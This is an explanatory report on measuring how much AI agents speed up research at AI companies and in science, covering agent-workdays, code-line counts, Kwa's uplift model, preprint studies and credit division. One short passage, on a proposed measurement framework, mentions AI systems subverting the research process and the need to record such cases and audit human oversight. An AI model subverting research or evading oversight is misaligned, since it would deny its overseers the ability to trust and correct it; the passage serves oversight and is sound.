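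### Agent-workdays

OpenAI also measures how long its agents run in eight-hour agent-workdays, adding up the time of agents that run simultaneously. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. In October, the figure was 5.7 per researcher.

The August figure is per working day, but the October figure is per calendar day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), and is 11 times the figure for May. If researchers work five days a week, 5.7 workdays of agent time per calendar day is about 8 per working day, so agent time per researcher grew about 2.6-fold between August and October, rather than the 1.8-fold calculated directly from the published figures. The conversion also fits OpenAI's report that agents ran for less time in total than people worked until June, since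 agents in May ran for 0.5 workdays per calendar day, or 0.7 per working day.

An agent-workday measures running time, so an agent that works for eight hours and fails adds as much to the total as one that succeeds. A faster model could do the same work in fewer agent-workdays. The total also rises when researchers run more agents at once. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running simultaneously at their daily peak.

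Spending has similar limits. At list prices, the median researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day in October, up 62% from September. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI warned that switching to more expensive models can also raise this figure. Both measures track inputs to research, so they can show that researchers rely on agents more, but not how much more they get done.

### Claude and researchers choosing the next step

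High-level planning was a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents wrote, and people still have their clearest advantage in research judgement. Anthropic tested smaller decisions, made in the middle of an investigation. It used Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were working on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found a moment in each session when the researcher chose a direction that sent the work off course for a while.

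Anthropic gave its models the work from a session up to the point where a person had suggested the next step, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had suggested the better step. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons. By April 2026, Mythos Preview won 64%.

Anthropic chose all 129 moments because the researcher's decision had gone wrong, so this result does not show that Claude makes better research decisions than people do. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong decision, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten goes wrong, the two rates imply that Claude would win about 24% of comparisons. It would win more than half only if over two-thirds of researchers' decisions were mistakes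 of this kind.

The judge also knew that the researcher's choice had led to a detour, while nobody had tried Claude's alternative, which might have led to a worse one. These problems affect every model that Anthropic tested on the same moments, so the rise over five months is better evidence than either figure alone. That rise is not very precise, because with 129 moments chance could move each figure by about 8 percentage points either way. The test also does not measure time, so the effect on productivity depends on how many hours a detour takes and whether researchers would take Claude's advice.

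### Measuring the share of work that AI does

Success rates cover only the tasks people delegate. A team that gives agents one easy task in ten could report 90% success while automating very little of its work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, instead tries to measure AI's share of all the company's AI research and development.

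Anthropic's index uses internal documents and messages to rate work on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, and weights each task by human working time. In August, Claude reached level 4, at which it "leads" the task, in 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

Weighting the tasks makes the index more informative than a simple count, but if the weights are current hours, they shrink for the tasks that AI speeds up most. The ratings also come partly from Claude. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

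Anthropic put Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks at 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude judge counted a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. This rate is hard to compare with OpenAI's 35% on long tasks because the difference could come from the models, the tasks or the judge.

Common measures would help with this. In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed a set of them for companies, governments and outside researchers. Some concern what AI is capable of, such as tests on research tasks and randomised trials comparing people with AI. Others concern what happens in practice:

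- staff surveys about productivity
- how researchers divide their time
- how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions
- the number of researchers
- how a company divides its computing power
- the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, instead of labour.

The proposal also covers human oversight. Companies would record cases in which an AI system subverted the research process, list what AI has permission to do, and check afterwards how well people's reviews had worked.

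Chan and colleagues recommend using the measures together because none tracks automation perfectly. For example, more AI use in important decisions would be a greater concern if defects in AI-written work were also increasing. They want companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research and other research, and governments to collect the sensitive figures confidentially.

How researchers divide their time is probably the most useful of these measures for estimating uplift, because Amdahl's law and the elasticity of substitution both require time shares. Time records are harder to collect than headcounts, and the proposal suggests that outside groups build time-tracking software.

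### Automating a task without saving time

Automating a task means that AI does it. A productivity gain means that people get more done, and one can happen without the other. Suppose a task takes a researcher h hours by hand. The researcher can instead spend d hours instructing an agent and checking its work. The agent succeeds with probability s, and if it fails, the researcher does the task by hand:

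expected time with AI = d + (1 − s) × h

Delegating a task to AI saves time only if the time spent delegating is less than the success rate multiplied by the time the task would take without AI. For a three-hour task, delegating has to take less than 41 minutes at a success rate of 23%, or less than 83 minutes at 46%.

| Time to instruct and check the agent | Uplift at 23% success | Uplift at 46% success |
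|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.07x | 1.42x |
| 90 minutes | 0.79x | 0.96x |

Doubling the success rate turns a tiny gain into a substantial one if checking is quick, but the agent still wastes time if checking is slow. Even an agent that always succeeded would give an uplift of only 1.2x if the researcher needed two and a half hours to check its work. The formula leaves out partial successes, which save some time, and unnoticed mistakes, which can waste far more time than the original task would have taken.

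Agents can also save time for people who never use them. OpenAI reports fewer posts in one of its main internal technical support channels and lower attendance at sessions where specialists help researchers with experiments. One team has stopped holding these sessions. A researcher who gets an answer from an agent in a few minutes may save a colleague half an hour, but the researcher's own records would not show that saving.

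AI can do a large share of the work even when the productivity gain is small. Redwood Research guessed that if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write a lot of code with little value. Suppose a team used to write 1,000 lines a week, and now writes 500 by hand while agents write 4,500. AI then writes 90% of the code, and the team produces five times as much. If a line from an agent is worth a fifth as much as one written by hand, the week's code is worth only 1.4 times as much as before.

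## Counting code and experiments

AI companies can count merged code more easily than any other product of their research, because the systems that store the code record every line and who added it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that lines merged per engineer per day were flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, once Claude could run code rather than only suggest it. According to Kwa, the count reached 2.5 times that earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

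Anthropic warns that the 8x increase in lines of code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because line counts measure quantity rather than quality. It attributes the increase to heavier use of AI, since it says it does not reward staff for writing more lines.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The remaining fifth could still be 1.6 times as much code per engineer as an engineer used to merge in total, although engineers now mostly direct and review. Anthropic explains that this remainder includes some of Claude's work that its records miss, as well as files that other software generated automatically.

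### OpenAI's code and experiments

OpenAI publishes similar counts. Its code per active contributor is several times what it was before 2025, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. OpenAI also counts experiments, which are closer to research results than lines of code are. The number per active experimenter rose through 2026, and in August it was the highest since tracking began in January 2025.

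The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, but OpenAI notes that its computing power has also grown significantly since 2025. Suppose ten researchers share computers that can run 100 experiments a month, and they have more experiments planned than the computers can run. If the company doubles that capacity, each researcher runs an average of 20 experiments a month instead of 10, with no help from AI. OpenAI does not estimate how much of the rise came from each cause.

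Experiments also differ in size. If a researcher replaces one large experiment with four small ones, the count quadruples, whether or not the researcher learns as much from them. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and in the following week the computing power allocated to training experiments on them fell by 59%. Researchers used more computing power for experiments on other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

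OpenAI calls counts of code and experiments easy to gather but hard to interpret, partly because the work that AI can't do becomes the bottleneck. In its November report, OpenAI divides research into inputs, process and outputs, and defines outputs as improvements in its models' capabilities. Code and experiments are part of the process. METR (2026) similarly finds Anthropic's 8x figure hard to translate into research productivity.

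Line counts carry some information. METR found a moderate correlation between the number of lines one staff member committed each day and its judge's estimates of how long that day's work with AI would have taken without it.

### Kwa's inference from code to researcher uplift

Kwa makes the most explicit attempt to turn a code count into researcher uplift, which he estimates at 2.83x. Like Redwood Research, he measures uplift by how much faster researchers would have to work without AI to produce as much. He treats research output (Y) as the product of two inputs, the quantity of code (C) and the quantity of everything else (N), including thinking, writing and talking to colleagues.

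Y = C^β × N^(1 − β)

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Suppose AI multiplies the quantity of code by M and does not help with anything else. Under this function, researchers do best by dividing their hours as before, so N stays the same. Dividing output with AI by output without it leaves:

U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift U is the square root of 8, or 2.83x. The result depends on these assumptions:

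- A line of code is as good as a line was before 2025 and does as much.
- Researchers spent half their time coding before AI.
- AI speeds up nothing except coding.
- Researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research.
- The elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1.
- Anthropic counts the same kinds of people as before, and their average describes its researchers.

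### Why the elasticity hardly matters at 8x

The assumption about elasticity matters least, although it looks the most arbitrary. Kwa replaces the Cobb-Douglas function with a more general one that allows any constant elasticity, and asks what uplift fits an eightfold rise in code.

The calculation works because Anthropic measured how much code people produced, not how fast they wrote it. If we knew only that AI made coding 8 times as fast per hour, the uplift would be 2.2x at an elasticity of 0.5 and 4.5x at an elasticity of 2. But the quantity of code also depends on how many hours people spend coding, and the hours depend on the elasticity. These are some of Kwa's results:

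| Elasticity | Speedup per hour of coding needed for 8x code | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

At an elasticity of 2, extra code replaces other work well, so researchers move most of their time into coding and need a speedup of only 4.8x to produce 8 times the code. At an elasticity of 0.5, extra code needs more of the other work to go with it, so researchers move their time there. Code output then grows eightfold only if coding becomes extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for the rest of the job. The overall gain is about the same in both cases, because the small speedup applies to most of the work and the huge one to only a little of it.

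Kwa shows why with an approximation for elasticities near 1, where σ is the elasticity and ln is the natural logarithm:

change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

When code easily replaces other work, moving time into coding brings an extra gain, which is the positive term in the brackets. A smaller speedup is also enough to explain the observed amount of code, which gives the negative term. The two terms cancel when ln M = 2, or M = e², about 7.39. At M = 8 the bracket is 2.16 − 2.08 = 0.08, so raising the elasticity by 1 changes the uplift by only about 2%.

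This stability happens to hold when code per person is 8 times the old level. At 20 times the old level, elasticities from 0.5 to 2 would give uplifts from 3.4x to 6.0x, and Kwa's formula would be much less useful without a separate measurement of the elasticity.

Kwa also uses the 8x figure to rule out low elasticities. If every piece of research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only double the amount of code, because researchers could at most double the hours they spend on other work. At an elasticity of 0.3, researchers would spend 3.5% of their time coding, which he finds implausible. He concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5.

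That conclusion depends on researchers producing only as much code as their research needs. Someone confident that code can't replace research judgement could instead conclude from the same 8x figure that researchers now write far more code than is useful.

### High-stakes and low-stakes code

AI probably helps more with a throwaway plotting script than with the code that controls a large training run, so Kwa's second version of the calculation separates low-stakes code from high-stakes code. He assumes the two complement each other, with an elasticity of 0.5, and that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. He keeps the elasticity between code and other work at 1.

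Suppose researchers used to split their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code. To produce 8 times as many lines in total, they need AI to make low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. They then produce about 11.8 times as much low-stakes code and 4.2 times as much high-stakes code. Because a surplus of one kind doesn't make up for a shortage of the other, the total value of the code rises to 6.2 times what it was, rather than 8. The uplift is the square root of 6.2, or 2.49x.

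The uplift is 2.33x if low-stakes code took 90% of coding time before AI, and 2.66x if it took 30%. Kwa considers shares outside this range implausible. A share above 90% would leave too little time for code review and large experiments, and a share below 30% would require speedups of more than 45x on low-stakes code. This version is also more sensitive to the elasticity between the two kinds of code. At a 30% share, the uplift varies by 17% either way as the elasticity goes from 0.5 to 2.

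The cube root is a guess, and a more pessimistic guess gives a much lower uplift. Suppose low-stakes code took a quarter of coding time, AI made it 29 times as fast, and AI helped with nothing else. If the elasticity of substitution between low-stakes code and other code is 1, the number of lines rises eightfold, but the uplift is only 1.5x.

Kwa thinks such an extreme split is unlikely because people now write very little code by hand, and because developers refused to give up AI for METR's trial. He also cites METR's survey, in which engineers and researchers reported an uplift of about 2x. This evidence suggests that AI helps with most code, but doesn't show how much AI helps with the hardest part.

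### Longer code for the same function

AI-written code is often longer than code a person would write for the same purpose. Kwa estimates the difference using the ten developers in METR's 2025 trial who had completed tasks both with and without AI. Their changes added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when METR allowed AI (95% confidence interval). The interval is wide, and the developers used much older models than today's. Some of the extra lines may also be additional features or tests rather than verbosity.

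Kwa's central estimate, which he calls sketchy, is 1.83x. Dividing the 8-fold rise in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise. The version with high-stakes and low-stakes code then gives an uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x, instead of 2.33x to 2.66x.

He argues that verbosity can't explain much more than that. Anthropic's count was already 2.5x in late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code, and in his experience the newer models are not much more verbose than the ones used then. Most of the growth from 2.5x to 8x should therefore be real.

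Code output still needs correcting for verbosity, but this argument limits the size of the correction. If staff in late 2025 were producing at least as much working software as before AI, verbosity can account for a factor of at most 2.5. Code output adjusted for length would then have risen at least 3.2-fold by mid-2026, which gives an uplift of at least 1.8x in the simplest version of the calculation. However, Kwa suggests that coding may have become so fast that researchers no longer read the code. In that case, the code could become more verbose and the limit would not hold.

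### Barely useful code

The eightfold rise also includes Cadillac tasks, which produce code that does something new but contributes little to research, such as a web page for watching an agent's progress. Kwa's calculation already partly accounts for them by assuming that each additional line is worth less than the one before. He thinks a further discount is right only if people write more of this code than is worth their time, or if there is far more of it to write than his function implies.

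Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, finds an uplift of 2x plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. Rush estimates that if AI-written code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the 8x falls to about 2.5x in real code. The same formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6x.

Kwa concludes that an uplift below 2x would require very large effects from verbosity, barely useful code or poor use of time. But his central estimate for verbosity already lowers the uplift to about 2x, so moderate effects in combination would be enough to bring it below 2x. His evidence fits an uplift of 2x to 2.5x from coding agents alone, but it also fits an uplift of 1.6x.

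### Coding because it is fun

Kwa's inference also depends on researchers spending their time where it produces the most research. He doubts this somewhat, partly because he believes writing code is often more fun than it used to be.

Suppose AI makes coding 5 times as fast, and the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1. A researcher who used to spend half of each week coding should still do so, for an uplift of 2.24x. But suppose the researcher enjoys working with agents and codes for 80% of the week instead. Code output rises 8-fold, but other work falls to 40% of its old level. The real uplift is the square root of 8 × 0.4, or 1.79x, while Kwa's formula would give 2.83x.

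Time records might not reveal the mistake. If Anthropic found that its researchers now spend about 80% of their time coding, they could be like the distracted researcher, or coding could be the best use of their time. In the row of Kwa's table with an elasticity of 2, researchers do best by coding for 83% of their time, and gain 2.91x. Someone would have to judge whether the extra code advanced the research to tell which explanation was right.

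Incentives can produce the same pattern even when enjoyment plays no part. Anthropic may not reward line counts, but managers and the press can easily see them, and some critics of Kwa's model expect staff to respond to that visibility. A contributor who merges ten small changes looks busier than one who spends the week deciding that an experiment isn't worth running.

### The contributors and their time

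Anthropic's count divides the code by the number of active contributors, meaning everyone who has merged code in the past twelve months. The average can therefore change for reasons unrelated to AI's effect on researchers. It falls if salespeople start merging small fixes and rises if occasional contributors drop out of the count. For example, if half of a company's contributors write 100 lines a day and the other half write 10, the average is 55. If the second half drop out of the count, the average becomes 100, a gain of 1.8x, even though the remaining contributors write no more code than before.

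Kwa thinks a large shift of this kind is unlikely at Anthropic. Rush is less sure and is more concerned than Kwa about whom the figure describes.

An average can also hide large differences between people. Anthropic describes the 8x as the output of a typical engineer, but Kwa notes that it is total code divided by the number of contributors, which doesn't show how much the median engineer produced. At OpenAI, a researcher at the 90th percentile used agents nearly ten times as much in October, measured by cost, as the median researcher.

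If one contributor in ten now writes 62 times as much code and the other nine write twice as much, the average is still 8x. Applying Kwa's formula to each person separately gives an average uplift of about 2.1x, instead of the 2.83x it gives when applied to the average, because each additional line adds less value when a person has already written many.

The value of β is also uncertain. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median answer of the people he asked, and he says a more thorough analysis should vary it. With M = 8, the uplift is 2x if researchers spent a third of their time coding before AI, 2.3x if they spent 40%, and 3.5x if they spent 60%. Going from a third to 60% changes the uplift far more than varying the elasticity between 0.5 and 2.

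Other errors would make the estimate too low. If AI also makes work other than coding 1.3 times as fast, the uplift rises from 2.83x to 3.22x. Code output was probably also still growing when Anthropic published, and extending the trend to the end of the second quarter puts it at more than 10 times the old level. Kwa weighs these points against the others and arrives at a central estimate of about 2.5x for coding agents alone.

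### How the choice of marker affects the result

Line counts are one of many ways to measure developers' productivity. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI coding assistants and found 187 different markers of productivity or related outcomes, including task time, commits, bugs, stress and satisfaction. The typical study used about five.

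How studies measured productivity affected whether AI seemed to help. Among the 27 studies that set out to measure productivity, 71% of the results based on developers' perceptions were positive and 7% were negative, compared with 55% and 14% of those based on objective measurements. Results were positive 82% of the time when a study only described a tendency, but 54% of the time when it tested the result statistically. Wittig and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory, because some papers contributed several results, and they recorded only the direction of each effect, not its size.

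Objective markers disagreed with one another too. Results on time were almost all positive, except for the time finished code waits for a colleague to review or approve it. Of three studies that measured this wait, one found a significant increase, one a significant decrease and one no significant difference. Results on activity, such as commits and pull requests, were mostly positive. Results on code quality were positive more often than negative, but two papers reported more bugs and issues, and another reported more revisions to each pull request. Whether a company concludes that a tool helps or does harm could therefore depend on whether it measures pull requests, waiting times or bugs.

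Only six of the 45 studies were long-term, so most could not have shown whether code caused problems months later. The review covers work published since 2023, much of it on assistants far weaker than today's agents. It is more useful as evidence about how people measure productivity than about how much AI helps now.

### Counts that would say more

A company could check how much of its merged code survives. Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day, of which 80 were still in place six months later, and now merges 800, of which 400 survive. Merged code has increased 8x, but surviving code has increased only 5x. This check matters at Anthropic because many staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is about equal to it now. If engineers have since rewritten some of the older code, the line count includes both the original and the rewrite.

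Counting the code that survives is not enough, because people rarely delete code they have forgotten. Companies could also record whether any experiment or product has run the code recently. An unused dashboard would then drop out of the count, while a short function that every training run depends on would remain.

Measures of productivity gains from AI should subtract the time spent reviewing code. Anthropic says that human code review became a new bottleneck as staff merged more code. If an engineer goes from 5 changes a week to 40, and each takes a colleague 15 minutes to review, the colleague's review time rises from 75 minutes a week to 10 hours. Line counts include the engineer's extra code but not the reviewer's extra hours. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change for defects. In a retrospective test, the company found that such a review would have caught about a third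 of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website.

Defects are a useful check if companies count them per feature, not per line. If a feature used to take 100 lines with one bug, and AI writes it in 200 lines with 1.5 bugs, the bugs per thousand lines fall from 10 to 7.5, although the feature has 50% more bugs. The effort of correcting mistakes before merging the code also matters. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that work OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can need substantial human correction.

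Verbosity is easier to test directly. A company could take samples of human-written and AI-written code and have a model delete as many lines from each as it can without changing what the code does. If the AI-written sample shrinks by half and the human sample by a fifth, the AI code was 1.6 times as verbose. The company would have to test research code and product code separately, since engineers may tidy code that customers depend on more carefully than a script for one experiment.

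In its study of the Codex code, Epoch AI counted estimated hours of work instead of lines, and told its judges that a 500-line renaming can be quick while a 60-line change to subtle logic can take a day. This method corrects for lines that are easy to write, but not for unnecessary ones. The share of core contributors' days with at least 24 hours' worth of merged work rose from 1% in the last quarter of 2025 to 8% in the second quarter of 2026.

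None of these checks would show whether the code was for research. Some critics of Kwa's estimate think most of the new code at Anthropic belongs to products such as Claude Code, which can win customers without improving the next model. The blogger thezvi recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had access to counts of lines and pull requests for the whole company and for some research teams during its investigation in autumn 2026. In the public report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

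## Papers, discoveries and the credit for them

Outside AI companies, analysts most often measure finished output by counting papers. Anyone can repeat the count using public databases, which is impossible with a company's private code. But the databases do not record who used AI, so analysts have to infer it from the papers' text.

### Papers drafted with language models

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, counted 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. The preprints came from the archives arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (the social sciences, law and the humanities).

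To find out who had used a language model, the team took abstracts from before 2023, when ChatGPT was not yet in common use, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. It compared the two versions to find words the model used more often than people did, then scored later abstracts by how closely their words matched the rewritten ones. It counted an author as an adopter from their first paper whose score passed a threshold.

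The team measured how each adopter's monthly submissions changed after adoption and compared this with the change for similar authors who never adopted. Adopters posted 36.2% more preprints on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. These figures exclude core AI research, where the number of papers was growing quickly anyway.

The increase was larger for people who, judging by their names and institutions, probably write in a second language. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43.0% more on arXiv and about 89% more on the other two archives, while authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries posted 23.7% to 46.2% more. This suggests that much of the gain came from help with writing English, since faster coding or better ideas should have helped both groups about equally.

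### Research that uses AI as a method

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for the use of AI in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2026. The papers were in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to recognise AI research from titles and abstracts, using papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75%.

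Most of these papers apply older machine learning, such as a neural network that sorts images of cells. A chemist who only had ChatGPT tidy up a manuscript would not count as an AI user here. Kusumegi's method, by contrast, would miss a paper that used a neural network if the researchers wrote their own abstract.

Scientists who used AI in this sense published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Those who went on to lead projects did so 1.37 years earlier. The threefold figure is much higher than Kusumegi and colleagues' 36% to 60% partly because it compares different people, while theirs measures changes in the same people's output. The threefold figure therefore also reflects existing differences between the groups, such as AI users' larger budgets. Hao and colleagues found a gap even among scientists in similar early-career positions,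 but acknowledge that they can't fully establish the cause.

### Whether AI caused the extra papers

Scientists who publish a lot have more chances to be counted as AI users. Suppose the AI papers, 0.75% of the total, were scattered at random. A scientist with 5 papers would have about a 4% chance of having written at least one of them, and a scientist with 100 papers a 53% chance. The AI users would then be unusually prolific on average even if AI had no effect on anyone's output.

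Comparing each author with their own past avoids this problem but introduces another, because adoption is dated from the author's first flagged paper. Suppose a scientist posts a paper every six months, in months 6, 12, 18 and so on, and the software first flags the one from month 18. If the data end in month 20, the scientist has two papers in the 17 months before adoption and one in the three months from adoption, so the monthly rate seems to have nearly tripled. If the data end in month 23, the apparent rise is still 42%. Subtracting the trend of authors who never adopt does not remove the error, because they have no starting date that coincides with a paper.

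In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and records, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) list the study by Kusumegi and colleagues among observational ones that associate language models with higher output. They caution that even if AI makes papers easier to produce, this does not establish that it caused an increase in submissions. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that the date when researchers adopt language models may depend on their productivity, though they say their results held up in additional analyses. The direction of their result seems plausible, especially given the differences between language groups, but the exact percentages are much less certain.

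Detection errors can also make the measured gap too small. Kusumegi and colleagues expect to have missed authors who heavily edited the model's text. If language models raise output by 50%, and 40% of the comparison group use them undetected, that group's output is 20% higher than it would be without AI, so the measured gain is only 25%. The method also doesn't identify which co-author used the model, so it may label a whole team as adopters because of one person.

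False alarms matter more when AI papers are rare. Hao's classifier had an F1 score of 0.875, on a 0-to-1 scale that combines the share of flagged papers that are AI papers with the share of AI papers that were flagged. But a classifier that wrongly flagged only one ordinary paper in 500 would produce about 82,000 false alarms in a set of 41.3 million, equal to more than a quarter of the papers Hao's team flagged.

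Disclosure by authors would be a more direct measure of AI use. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the share of mathematics preprints disclosing substantive use of AI rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 14% in the first 20 days of August. Habits are changing quickly, but some of the increase may reflect greater openness about AI use.

A random event that leads some scientists to take up AI would avoid most of these problems. Wang and colleagues produced one in a trial that sent AI-written comments to preprint authors. Among authors who had hardly used language models before, those who were sent comments used the models more over the following year than those who were not. Researchers could now compare how many papers the two groups wrote. Suppose the comments led an extra 2% of authors to use AI and raised the group's average output by 0.5%. Dividing 0.5% by 2%, as trials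 do to get from the effect of access to the effect of use, gives a gain of 25% for authors who took up AI because of the comments, assuming the comments did not affect output in any other way.

### Why more papers need not mean more knowledge

Kusumegi and colleagues also checked whether preprints had been published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Longer sentences and words went with a higher chance of publication for papers that people wrote themselves, but a lower chance for papers with signs of AI help. The team found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Polished prose is therefore no longer a sign of careful research, though this does not show that papers written with AI are worse on average.

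Reviewers therefore have to spend more time on the substance of each paper while also having more papers to read. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) describes this as a shift from a production bottleneck to a verification bottleneck. Suppose reviewers in a field have 1,500 hours a month for 100 papers, or 15 hours each. If authors submit 36% more papers and reviewers have no more time, each paper gets about 11 hours. The field then produces more papers, but each is less reliable.

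Hao and colleagues tried to measure breadth directly. They used a language model to map papers, with similar papers close together, and measured how much of the map a sample covered. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that scientists were working in parallel on popular problems without building on each other's results. The narrowing was linked to data availability, since AI research concentrates where data are plentiful.

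*The Real Reason Science Is Broken*, a commentary in Persuasion, describes this as scientists studying a narrower range of topics. However, the 4.63% compares AI papers with other papers and does not measure how science changed over time. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so science as a whole could be covering a wider range of topics than before even if AI papers cover a narrower one.

Kusumegi and colleagues found signs of broader reading. After adopting language models, authors were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were on average about four months newer and had slightly fewer citations. Scientists can read more widely while working on the same popular questions, so the two findings are compatible. The findings also concern different uses of AI, since a chatbot can find an obscure book, whereas a neural network needs a large dataset.

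*Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) examines both the number of articles and what they are about. It can't attribute the changes it finds to AI, because all researchers gained access to language models at about the same time and nobody recorded who used them.

Team size also affects measured output per author. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) found that, in *PLOS ONE*, authors who were not native English speakers worked in smaller teams and less often with native speakers after 2022, perhaps because they no longer needed a colleague to help with the English. If a team of four becomes a team of three and writes as many papers as before, each member's share of a paper rises from a quarter to a third, so output per author rises by 33%.

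Some effects also take years to appear. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. They compared proteins rather than scientists, so they did not have to work out who used AI. Basic research on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. The rate at which laboratories determined structures by experiment hardly changed. Hill and Stein have so far found no sign that early drug development is targeting the newly predicted proteins, though it could do so later. The measured gain from AlphaFold therefore depends on whether a study counts basic research papers or new drugs.

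### The Toner-Rodgers paper

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, posted a paper that seemed to solve many of these problems. According to The Decoder's *AI-supported research discovers 44% more new materials than conventional teams*, the paper described an unnamed American company with more than 1,000 researchers that had given randomly selected teams an AI tool for designing materials. Teams with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patent applications. The Decoder (2025) later reported a third result, 17% more product innovations.

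Unlike the studies of publications, the paper appeared to use random assignment of AI and to measure discoveries that the company could turn into products. It also contained plausible details, such as larger gains for the best scientists, who were better at recognising which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing. *The Economist*, *The Wall Street Journal*, the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress all cited it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

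MIT disowned the paper in *Assuring an accurate research record*, a statement dated 16 May 2025. After a confidential review, the university said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Two MIT economists whom the paper acknowledges, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, had raised concerns with the university and now asked people not to rely on the findings. MIT asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn because the author had not done so himself. Citing student privacy, MIT did not say in the statement what was wrong with the data.

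Random assignment protects against a biased comparison but not against unreliable data. Because the company was unnamed, outsiders could not ask it to confirm that the trial took place, and they had no data to reanalyse. The paper had circulated for six months before MIT's statement, and its figures may still appear in reports that cited it. Anyone who used the 44% in an estimate should remove it instead of giving it less weight. The withdrawn paper provides no evidence on whether AI tools speed up materials research.

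Most of the figures from AI companies also come from private data, including Anthropic's code counts and OpenAI's success rates. They are easier to check than Toner-Rodgers's because the companies are named and many employees would notice a false figure, but outsiders still can't repeat the calculations. Companies can address this by letting outside researchers see the records, as Anthropic did when METR spent 11 weeks reviewing its work. The data in the studies of preprints contain little information about how scientists worked, but critics could look for errors in the method without anyone's permission.

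### Dividing the credit for a result

Even with reliable data, it is difficult to say how much of a joint result is due to AI. Suppose a researcher working alone would produce 4 units of useful results in a month, an AI alone would produce 1, and the two together produce 10. Without the AI, 6 of the 10 units would be lost, and without the researcher, 9 would be. If we credit each with the share that would be lost without them, the AI gets 60% and the researcher gets 90%, which adds up to 150%.

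The two would produce only 5 units if they worked separately. The other 5 exist only because they work together, and the excess arises because both calculations count those 5 in full. At an AI company, some of the credit would also go to computers, since the company would lose nearly all of its research results without them.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing credit into shares that add up to the total. Each participant's share is what they add when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. For example, if a researcher adds 4 when joining first and 9 when joining after the AI, the researcher's share is 6.5. If the AI adds 1 when joining first and 6 when joining second, its share is 3.5, and the two shares add up to the total of 10.

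| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much more does the researcher produce with AI? | 10 / 4 | 2.5x |
| How much would be lost without the AI? | (10 − 4) / 10 | 60% |
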